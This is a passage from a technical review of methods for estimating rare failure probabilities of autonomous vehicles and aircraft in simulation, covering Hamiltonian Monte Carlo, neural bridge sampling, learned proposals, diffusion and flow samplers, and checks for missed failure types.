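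The tester does not normally know M. Scher and colleagues start with a guess and increase it if the sampler removes the whole ellipse. However, a guess that is slightly too low can remove valid angles without ever removing the whole ellipse, so the chain samples from the wrong distribution even in the limit.

They handle other noise distributions with a *normalizing flow*, an invertible neural network that transforms normal variables into variables with the required distribution. They also weight each sample by how much the flow stretches space at that point, which appears to be a mistake. If the flow is accurate, transformed normal samples already have the required distribution, so the weights would bias the estimate unless the flow stretches space equally everywhere.

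Except in a two-variable example, they chose problems with common failures so that they could compare the results with plain simulation.

| Problem | Their estimate | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Car with noise on 240 lidar rays over 200 steps | 0.5% | 0.4 ± 0.05% |
| Plane landing on a wire, uncertain starting position | 0.85% | 0.60 ± 0.08% |
| Plane landing on a wire, noise in the elevator control | 0.026% | 0.13 ± 0.02% |

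The car result is encouraging because each run has 48,000 noise variables. But the last estimate is too low by a factor of five, and the plain simulation's error is much too small to explain the difference.

Scher and colleagues prove an error bound for linear systems. With ten stages, each with a probability of at least 0.5 and 250 samples, there is at most a 0.25% chance that the estimate exceeds twice the true probability. The bound assumes independent samples, but samples from a chain are only approximately independent. It also limits only overestimates, while a safety case mainly needs protection against underestimates, such as the one for the elevator noise. Scher and colleagues leave a bound for black-box systems to future work. They also warn that the method may not work for chaotic systems, in which a small change in the noise leads to a completely different run.

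The sampled failures can still help with diagnosis. The failed landings under elevator noise shared a negative disturbance 0.21 seconds into the flight.

### Neural bridge sampling

In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues sample in stages using a softened failure condition. They give each run a safety score f and count it as a failure if f is at most γ. At each stage, they multiply the nominal density of a safe run by e^(−β(f − γ)) and leave the density of failures unchanged. The first stage uses β = 0, which gives the nominal distribution, and β increases from stage to stage. For a run with a score 2 above γ, the multiplier is 0.14 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 5.

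Because this penalty has a slope, HMC can use the gradient of f to move towards failure. A hard threshold gives no such direction. Each stage has four steps:

1. Choose the next β so that the average factor by which the density falls is α, for example 0.1.
2. Resample the trajectories, favouring those whose density falls least.
3. Move each one with several HMC steps.
4. Estimate the ratio between the total probability masses of the new stage and the old one.

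The algorithm stops when a large enough share of the trajectories are failures. It then estimates P(E) as the product of all the ratios and that share.

The fourth step uses *bridge sampling*, which needs samples from both stages. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the old and new unnormalised densities. The ratio of the new mass to the old equals the average of √(ρ₂/ρ₁) over the old samples divided by the average of √(ρ₁/ρ₂) over the new ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two distributions overlap substantially. Sinha and colleagues increase the overlap by training a normalizing flow at each stage to map its samples to a standard normal distribution. The mapping preserves the total masses and therefore their ratio. Training the flow needs no simulator runs, but using it in the estimate takes two extra runs per trajectory at each stage.

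They prove that, for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and α = 0.1, the number of stages approaches six as the number of trajectories and chain steps grows. Under the same conditions, the gain over plain simulation is proportional to 1/(p · (log p)²), so the method helps more as failures become rarer. The guarantee requires the chains to move freely around each distribution.

Every method had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs. The table gives the typical relative error over ten trials, which is the square root of the paper's mean squared error.

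| Problem | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Multilevel splitting | Bridge sampling without flows | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing program A | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
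| Racing program B | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The hill-climbing result shows how sampling with chains can fail. The system is a neural-network controller that other researchers had formally verified for a range of starting positions, but only at a starting speed of zero. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, and the controller then failed about once in 60,000 runs. These failures occupy a thin, curved region in which chains move slowly, so multilevel splitting was less accurate than plain simulation. The flows helped because they straighten the region before the chain moves through it.

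The rockets had to land within 15 m of a target while wind, represented by 100 variables, pushed them off course. The designers wanted to know whether the failure probability was below 10⁻⁵. Neural bridge sampling showed with confidence that Rocket 1 did not meet that limit. Plain simulation with the same budget could not show this.

The two racing programs had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but program A had a very low score about 2.6 times as often as program B. Sinha and colleagues' simulator includes a rendering engine that provides no gradients, so they fitted a statistical model to the score and used the model's gradients instead. The reference probabilities came from 2 million plain runs. These would contain only about 19 failures for program B, so its reference probability has a standard error of about 23%. The errors in the last two rows cover only the variation between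 trials.

Sinha and colleagues also warn against the simpler method of using gradients to push each nominal draw downhill until it fails. In the two-variable test, this collapses the draws onto two lines, and the resulting failures have almost none of the variety in the failure distribution. HMC avoids this because its motion preserves volume and so does not squeeze the samples together.

### Estimating the look-ahead probability for several cars

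The look-ahead rule draws exactly from the failure distribution if the sampler has h(s), the probability of failure from each state s. Corso and colleagues could tabulate h for two cars, but a table for five cars would be far too large to store.

They instead split the scene into four pairs, each consisting of the car under test and one other car, and compute a table for each pair. A small neural network then combines the four answers:

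h(s) ≈ w₀(s) · b(s) + w₁(s) · h₁(s) + … + w₄(s) · h₄(s)

The terms h₁ to h₄ are the failure probabilities from the pair tables, and b is an estimate that the network learns from scratch for situations the pairs do not explain. The weights w₀ to w₄ add up to one and depend on the state, so the network can give the most weight to whichever car matters most. To train the network, Corso and colleagues simulate the full scene with the current estimate of h. They label each visited state with zero if the run ended safely, and otherwise with the importance weight of the rest of the run. The average label for a state is its true failure probability.

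In this scene, the car under test must turn left across traffic from both directions. The comparison includes the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the samples closest to failure and draws the next samples from it.

| Sampler | Failure rate | Average log-likelihood of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| Uniform choice of disturbances | 3.3% | −7.37 |
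| Cross-entropy method | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Pair tables and network | 22.2% | −0.95 |

The new sampler produced failures about 200 times as often as plain simulation, and its failures were much more likely than those from uniform disturbances. In one failure it found, an oncoming car signals a turn but drives straight on, and the car under test pulls out in front of it. But the failures from plain simulation, which are exact draws, were more likely on average than the new sampler's, so the new sampler still produces failures in somewhat the wrong proportions.

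Importance weights can correct errors in h, but only for failures that the sampler can produce. Four cars with seven possible disturbances each have 2,401 combinations per step, so Corso and colleagues let only one car receive a disturbance at a time, which leaves 28. If the four cars had independent disturbances, two or more would be disturbed together in about one of every 300 steps. The sampler can never produce a failure that depends on such a step. The look-ahead rule also fails for a driving program with internal memory, unless the tester includes that memory in the state.

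### Proposals that depend on the state

In their 2024 paper, Delecki and colleagues skip the calculation of h and learn the disturbances directly. A neural network takes the current state and returns the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, from which the sampler draws the next disturbance. The network begins by imitating the nominal distribution. Each training round then has four steps:

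1. Simulate a batch of new trajectories, using the network to choose the disturbances.
2. Calculate each trajectory's importance weight and multiply it by a softened failure condition.
3. Pair each new trajectory with one from a stored set, and replace the stored one with probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old, or with certainty if the ratio is above one.
4. Train the network to make the disturbances in the stored trajectories more likely.

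The third step is a Markov chain that proposes complete new trajectories instead of small changes. This lets it jump from one type of failure to another, but only if the network already produces both. The softened condition rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as a run approaches and passes the failure threshold, so the chain can make progress before it has found any failures.

The stored trajectories only approximate the failure distribution. The probability estimate instead uses all the simulated trajectories, with ordinary importance weights and the true failure condition, so it is unbiased even if the network is poor, as long as the network can produce every failure. But a poor network makes the estimate vary a lot. It is too low in most trials, and occasionally a failure with a huge weight makes it far too high.

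Delecki and colleagues ran ten trials of 50,000 simulations on each of four problems. The table gives the average size of the relative error.

| Problem | Disturbances per run | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy method | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 500 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
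| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1,200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The reference probabilities come from 10 million plain runs each and have standard errors of about 4% to 7%, so the 6% error on the pendulum is no larger than the uncertainty in the reference.

The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way, and its estimates were about half the true value. The state-dependent network learned to push the pendulum whichever way it was already leaning, which produces falls in both directions. On the F-16, the network increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre until it was too late.

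A normal distribution has only one peak, so the network cannot represent a state in which a strong push in either direction leads to failure but a weak one does not. The network also takes only the state as input, while the exact rule depends on the time remaining as well. For example, a nearly upright pendulum needs a harder push to fail if the run is about to end. So even with unlimited training, the proposal would remain approximate, and the tester would still need the importance weights.

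### Diffusion models trained towards failure

A diffusion model that generates complete disturbance trajectories can represent distributions with many peaks. Training one normally requires many examples, which here would have to be failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* describes DiFS, a method that collects these failures during training.

The model takes a robustness value as an extra input and learns to generate trajectories with that robustness. It first trains on ordinary runs and their measured robustness. In each later round, the tester requests trajectories with robustness values spread evenly between failure and the current threshold, simulates them, and records their actual robustness. The threshold then moves to a level that a fixed share of them reached, usually half, and the model trains again on all the runs that met the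 previous threshold. Training ends when that share of the generated trajectories are failures.

To generate trajectories at a robustness level that no run has reached yet, the model must extrapolate. The trajectories may miss that level, but the simulator measures their true robustness, so the model trains on correct labels. There is no similar correction for how often the model generates each kind of trajectory. Training does not weight the generated trajectories by their nominal probability, so if the model produces too many of one kind in an early round, the next round trains on that excess. DiFS is therefore approximate even with unlimited simulation, unless the model is exact at every stage.

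The five test problems have from 2 to 1,200 random variables. Delecki, Schlichting and their co-authors got reference samples by running plain simulations, which took more than a year of computing time for the lander.

| Problem | Random variables | Budget for DiFS | Plain runs for reference | Failure probability | Time for plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test | 2 | 50,000 | 10 million | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | under an hour |
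| Pendulum | 100 | 50,000 | 20 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 days |
| Intersection | 96 | 100,000 | 6 million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 days |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 100,000 | 2 billion | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 520 days |
| F-16 | 1,200 | 100,000 | 10 million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 days |

The first probability is probably a misprint. A failure requires one standard normal variable to be below −3 or above 3 and another to be above 3. This has probability 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is also the figure Sinha and colleagues give for the same problem.

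The baselines were a cross-entropy method that fits two normal distributions instead of one, and *adaptive stress testing*, which uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures. The comparison used the share of generated trajectories that failed and two measures of similarity to the reference failures, *density* and *coverage*. Both measures use a small neighbourhood around each reference failure. Density is the average number of these neighbourhoods that a generated failure falls into, so it is high when the generated failures lie where reference failures are common. Coverage is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure.

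A sampler that makes the pendulum fall only to the left can have high density, but its coverage will be about half. Coverage is less sensitive to wrong proportions, because one generated failure is enough to cover a neighbourhood. A sampler that produced 95% of its falls to the left and 5% to the right could still have nearly full coverage with enough samples.

The paper reports that DiFS outperformed both baselines in fidelity, diversity and sample efficiency. The lander is the hardest of these tests, since 100,000 plain runs would have only about a 5% chance of producing even one failure. To estimate the failure probability, a tester would also need the density of each generated trajectory under the diffusion model, so that importance weights can correct the proportions. Diffusion models can in principle provide this density with additional computation.

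### Searching inside a normalizing flow

*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) uses a normalizing flow trained once on ordinary simulation results. The flow maps outcomes, such as a vehicle's final position and heading, to points in a *latent space*, where they follow a standard normal distribution. Ordinary outcomes may lie in thin curved bands with empty space between them, where most draws from a simple proposal distribution would land. In the latent space, these outcomes form a single round cloud that is easier to search with a simple proposal.

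The tester supplies a set of failing outcomes, either from the training runs or by specifying the corners of an unsafe region. The method maps these outcomes into the latent space and finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains them. It then uses importance sampling to move the proposal distribution towards the ellipsoid, scoring samples by their distance to it, and maps the resulting samples back to outcomes.

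This search needs no further simulator runs, and the tester can reuse the same flow if the definition of failure changes. Kruse and colleagues tested it on a wheeled robot, a racing car drifting around a corner and the F-16. They trained the robot's flow on 100,000 runs and the racing car's on 500,000. They report better sample efficiency and failure coverage than when the same importance samplers search the original space.

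The estimate depends on the flow and the ellipsoid, so it approaches the true failure probability only if both are accurate. If failures have probability 10⁻⁶, a training set of 100,000 runs will usually contain none, and the flow has to extrapolate the shape of the distribution in the failure region. More importance samples reduce the random error but do not improve that extrapolation.

Kruse and colleagues argue that the ellipsoid is conservative because it covers more than the points it was built from. It does contain those points, but the flow distorts shapes, so an ellipsoid around the mapped corners of an unsafe region may leave out part of the region's interior. The method also finds only outcomes near failures the tester has already supplied, so it is better suited to measuring a known type of failure than to discovering a new one. A tester would still have to find disturbances that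 lead the real system to those outcomes.

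## Checking an approximate sampler and choosing between methods

Samplers that search for an unknown failure region can miss part of it or produce its failures in the wrong proportions. How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to learn.

### How much error each task allows

Almost any error in the sampler is acceptable for falsification. The simulator confirms every failure, so even a badly biased sampler cannot produce a false counterexample. The only harmful outcome is finding no failures, because a tester may take this as evidence that the system is safe.

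The tester finds the most likely failure by comparing p(x) across the failures sampled. This comparison does not depend on how often the sampler produced each failure, but the sampler has to reach the region that contains the most likely one.

Ranking failure types requires correct proportions. A type's share can be wrong by at most the total variation distance, so if two types make up 60% and 40% of failures, a distance below 0.1 cannot reverse their order, but a distance of 0.2 can. If the tester knows the proposal density q(x), importance weights can correct the shares among the types the sampler reaches.

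Estimating P(E) is the most demanding task. Even 1,000 exact draws from the failure distribution show the share of each failure type but not how often the system fails. The tester also needs the weights or, in multilevel splitting, the share of runs that passed each threshold. The sampler must also reach every type of failure that contributes noticeably to P(E).

### A missing failure type and a small error bar

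Suppose a driving system fails in one run in a million. Crashes after another car brakes suddenly have probability 6 × 10⁻⁷, and crashes after another car cuts in have probability 4 × 10⁻⁷. A sampler has learned to produce braking crashes but not cut-in crashes. Half its draws are braking crashes, in the right proportions relative to one another, and the other half are safe runs.

Each crash then has weight 6 × 10⁻⁷/0.5 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, and each safe run counts as zero. The average is 6 × 10⁻⁷, with a relative standard error of 1/√n after n draws.

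| Draws | Typical estimate of P(E) | Typical 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 to 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.88 to 6.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 million | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.988 to 6.012 × 10⁻⁷ |

The true value, 10 × 10⁻⁷, is outside all three intervals. More draws only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

This can happen even with an unbiased estimator. Suppose the sampler can produce cut-in crashes, but only once in a billion draws. Each such crash has weight 4 × 10⁻⁷/10⁻⁹ = 400. In 99,999 of 100,000 experiments with 10,000 draws each, no cut-in crash appears and the estimate is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. In the remaining experiment, the estimate jumps to 0.04. The average over all the experiments is correct, but no single experiment gives a useful estimate.

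Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this happens for a normal variable that fails in either tail when the proposal is centred on only one of the two failure boundaries. In the earlier toy problem, for example, where failures lie beyond ±5, 10,000 draws from a normal proposal centred on +5 give an estimate of half the true probability, with a reported standard error of about 2.4%. If the lower tail began at −4.5 instead, it would contain most of the failures, and the estimate would be 13 times too low with the same reported error. A longer version, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), warns that the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting can underestimate in the same way.

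### Why effective sample size does not reveal the gap

In the example, all the crashes have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 100%. The formula uses only the weights of the draws the sampler made, so any crashes that the sampler missed don't affect the result. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* gives a more extreme case. After a resampling step, all weights are equal, so the formula gives the maximum value even if every sample is a copy of the same one.

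Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, measured the effect in neural networks trained to sample from a given density. A sampler that reproduced one of eight separate peaks had an effective sample size of 98% to 99.6% but missed 87% of the probability. Trained networks that reached two of the eight peaks had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% but missed 78% to 87% of the probability. Xu also proves that if a sampler is accurate to within about 5% in the regions it reaches, its effective sample size is at least 82%, however much of the probability it misses.

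A low value still shows that the sampler produces failures in the wrong proportions. Comparing the average weight with an independent estimate of P(E) would reveal the missing 40% in the example, but it cannot detect wrong proportions among the failures that the sampler does reach.

### Three checks and what they can miss

A tester can check an approximate sampler by loosening the definition of failure until plain simulation produces enough examples. Suppose one nominal run in 1,000 comes within 2 m of a collision. Keeping only those runs is rejection sampling, so they are exact draws from the distribution of near misses. The tester then runs the approximate sampler with the same threshold and compares the two sets. If 40% of near misses involve a cut-in, ten exact draws have a 99.4% chance of including at least one cut-in. Collecting ten takes about 10,000 plain runs, or five and a half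 days on one machine at the truck planner's 47 seconds per run.

This check assumes that near misses resemble crashes. If cut-in crashes happen without any increase in cut-in near misses, they make up only 0.04% of the near misses, and 100,000 plain runs have a 4% chance of including one. A sampler that passes at the loose threshold can also fail at the strict one, because a Markov chain that moves freely between near misses may get stuck when it is restricted to crashes.

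The tester can also start the sampler several times from different points. If one start gives an estimate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ and another gives 4 × 10⁻⁷, at least one estimate is incomplete. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the starts can miss the same failure type. If 90% of starts lead to braking crashes, ten starts will all do so 35% of the time. A failure type can also be common in operation but hard for the search to find. If only 1% of starts lead to it, 32 starts will miss it 72% of the time, and the tester needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

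Xu's test compares the peaks found by repeated starts with those found by a quarter of the starts, and accepts the result if the larger search finds nothing new. In 60 trials on artificial problems, it accepted 16 results, 15 of them accurate to within 0.01. For the other, both searches had found the same four of eight peaks. The test needs first and second derivatives, which most driving simulators do not provide. Xu also proves that, without further assumptions, no finite number of evaluations can rule out a missing peak.

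The tester can also set aside a batch of nominal runs, which can contain any type of failure. Kruse and colleagues reserved between 1 million and 10 million such runs per problem to evaluate their samplers. In the example, a single cut-in crash would expose the gap, but the tester would need 7.5 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. At 47 seconds each, these would take one machine 11 years. A smaller batch can still put an upper bound on the size of the gap, using the 3/n rule.

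### Mixing nominal runs into the proposal

Nominal runs can also be included in the estimate. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a share α of their samples from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the nominal distribution, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With an even split, the limit is 2, so a cut-in crash could no longer have a weight of 400.

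Because the weights are bounded, Dietrich and colleagues can prove an upper bound on the failure probability. With confidence 1 − β,

P(E) ≤ Z + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here Z is the average weight over N draws, with safe runs counted as zero, and V is the sample variance of these values. (The theorem as printed extends the square root over the last term too, but the proof does not.)

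The last term accounts for failures that the draws may have missed. For 95% confidence and an even split, it is about 17/N. With 10,000 draws in the crash example, the estimate would still be 6 × 10⁻⁷, but the bound would be 0.0017, which is correct and very loose. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take more than 17 million draws, while 3 million plain runs without a failure would give the same bound.

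The method is more useful for failures that are less rare. If P(E) is one in 1,000 and the proposal is close to ideal, a million draws give a bound about 2% above the estimate, compared with 5% for plain simulation. Dietrich and colleagues found a similar advantage in a test of adaptive cruise control. The gap between their bound and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for plain simulation shrank in proportion to 1/√N.

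### A bound that counts unknown regions as failures

Deep-PrAE, a method by Arief and colleagues, deliberately overestimates the failure set. It assumes that making disturbances more extreme never turns a failure into a safe run. For example, if a following car stays safe when the car ahead brakes at 2 m/s² and then at 3 m/s², it must also stay safe when the car ahead brakes more gently both times. Each safe run therefore shows that a box of disturbances is safe.

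The method has two stages:

1. Run any failure sampler, simulate its draws, and train a neural network to separate failures from safe runs. Adjust the network's threshold until every disturbance it classifies as safe lies in one of the boxes.
2. Estimate the probability of everything that the network does not classify as safe, using importance sampling.

The second-stage set contains all of E, so its probability is at least P(E). If the first stage never reached the cut-in crashes, no safe box would contain them, and the method would count that whole region as failing. The NASA bounding-set method also encloses all failures, but it needs a safe region around the nominal values.

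The second stage needs no further simulator runs, but it does need a proposal that covers every part of the enlarged set. The network's structure gives the set a boundary made of flat pieces, so an optimiser can find the most likely point, exclude the region that this point covers, and repeat until nothing remains. The proposal is a mixture of normal distributions centred on these points.

Arief and colleagues tested the method on a two-variable problem with two separate failure regions and probabilities as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. With 30,000 samples, the true value always lay between their upper and lower bounds. A cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one region and gave an estimate about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting was 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy method with two normal distributions performed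 well, but choosing two requires knowing how many regions to expect.

Another test simulated a car following a human driver for 60 seconds, with 15 random accelerations of the lead car. Plain simulation found no crashes in 10,000 runs, so it couldn't provide a reference value for the crash probability. The single-normal cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting gave lower estimates of this probability than a cross-entropy method with 64 normal distributions, which suggests that they missed some crashes. Using the boxes directly, without a network to smooth their boundary, gave looser bounds and required 5,644 normal distributions instead of 42.

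The guarantee depends on the assumption about extreme disturbances, which this driving problem satisfies only approximately. The assumption could easily be false in the left turn, where the oncoming car might cause a collision if it speeds up moderately but clear the intersection in time if it speeds up more. In a later talk, *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), Arief says that the bound becomes loose with many variables and that it may be hard to guarantee that the enlarged set contains every failure. He recommends the method when an upper bound is enough, but not when the tester needs an accurate failure rate.

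### When the nominal distribution is wrong

None of these checks detects an error in p(x), because even exact sampling only reproduces the model's failure distribution. Suppose a cut-in crash requires two independent disturbances, and each is twice as common on the road as in the model. The true probability of a cut-in crash is then 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, not the model's 4 × 10⁻⁷. The total crash probability rises from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, and cut-ins replace braking as the main cause of crashes.

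Errors in the spread of a continuous disturbance can matter even more. If the standard deviations of the starting offset and every gust in the runway problem were 10% larger, the failure probability would rise from 4 × 10⁻¹³ to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

Driving data can reduce these errors, but rare combinations require a lot of it. Measuring a disturbance with probability 0.001 per step to within 10% takes about 100,000 recorded steps, or five hours of driving in comparable situations at 0.18 seconds per step. Checking whether two such disturbances in a row have probability 10⁻⁶, as independence implies, takes about 5,000 hours. If each step probability is uncertain by 10% in the same direction, the probability of a failure that needs two disturbances is uncertain by about 20%, so reducing the sampling error to 1% achieves little.

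DNV therefore says that guarantees from simulation depend on the nominal distribution p(x) and the simulator being realistic enough. A tester can show how much the estimate of P(E) depends on p(x) by reporting it for several plausible versions of p(x).

### Reusing old runs

Recalculating P(E) for a revised nominal distribution p′(x) does not always require new simulations. The same disturbances still produce the same outcome, so the tester can give each old failure the weight p′(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the distribution that produced it. This works under three conditions:

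- The system under test and the simulator have not changed. A software update can change E, so the tester has to simulate the old trajectories again.
- The old sampler could produce every failure that is possible under p′. If it never disturbed two cars at once, its runs cannot show how often that causes a crash.
- The new weights are not too unequal.

The last condition is harder to meet with more variables. Suppose the old runs came from independent normal disturbances and the new model increases every standard deviation by 10%. Across all runs, the effective sample size is about 78% of the draws with 11 variables and 10% with 100. With 1,200 variables, as in the F-16 problem, it is practically zero. If any standard deviation grows by more than 41%, the weights have infinite variance. As *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* notes, the usual formula cannot show this, because its value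 is never below one.

Reweighting also cannot add failures that the original runs did not contain. The truck planner's 2,000 runs without a collision would still give an estimate of zero under any new noise model.

### Choosing a method

A tester who has a description φ can first compare c/P(φ), the average time rejection sampling needs to produce one trajectory that satisfies φ, with s, the time to simulate that trajectory. Here c is the time to draw and test one candidate. If P(φ) is unknown, a short trial is often enough to estimate or bound it. At one microsecond per candidate, a minute of sampling tests 60 million trajectories, and if none passes, P(φ) is probably below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

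| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| φ is known and c/P(φ) is small compared with s | Rejection sampling |
| φ is rarer and bounds independent disturbances separately | Direct draws within the bounds |
| φ is rarer and allows alternatives with known probabilities | Choice in proportion to probability, with correction for overlaps |
| φ is rarer and bounds up to about 100 correlated normal disturbances | Minimax tilting |
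| φ is rarer and has no practical exact sampler | Approximate constrained sampling with importance weights |
| Only the simulator can test the condition, and the budget allows about 1/P(E) runs for one failure or 100/P(E) for a 10% error | Plain simulation |
| Only the simulator can test the condition, and the budget is smaller | A sampler that learns where failures are, with checks that depend on the task |

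For the last row, the best sampler depends on what the simulator provides. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs gradients, and multilevel splitting needs a measure of how close a run came to failing. If runs are slow, have few inputs and return only pass or fail, the tester can fit a statistical model that predicts failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) does this for a neural network that detects runways, with the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway as the two inputs. The method places new runs where the model's predictions are uncertain, near the predicted failure boundary or inside the predicted failure region. Fitting the model takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, so the method suits tests with few, slow runs.

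If a tester wants 10,000 left-turn trajectories with major speedups in the first two steps, and each simulation takes a millisecond, the simulations take ten seconds in total. Rejection sampling takes about a second per trajectory, or nearly three hours in total. The tester should therefore set the two speedups directly, which gives exact draws that need none of the checks above. Multiplying the share of these trajectories that crash by P(φ) = 10⁻⁶ gives the probability of a crash that begins with these speedups, but not of crashes that begin differently. If each simulation took 47 seconds instead, rejection sampling would add only about 2% to the total time, so a special sampler would hardly be worth writing.

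The truck planner is a harder case because the tester has no description of its failures and each run takes 47 seconds. A budget of 50,000 runs would take one machine 27 days. The tester can use any search method to find a single collision, stopping at the first success. Ranking types of collision requires a sampler with a known q(x), several independent starts and a comparison of near misses with plain simulation. Even these checks would not justify a firm claim that the collision probability under the chosen noise model is below one in a million. Deep-PrAE's assumption is also hard to defend here, since a larger perception error might make the truck brake earlier and avoid the crash. With 1,000 machines, 3 million plain runs would take less than two days. If none ended in a collision, they would support the one-in-a-million claim with 95% confidence, without relying on a sampler to find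 every type of failure.
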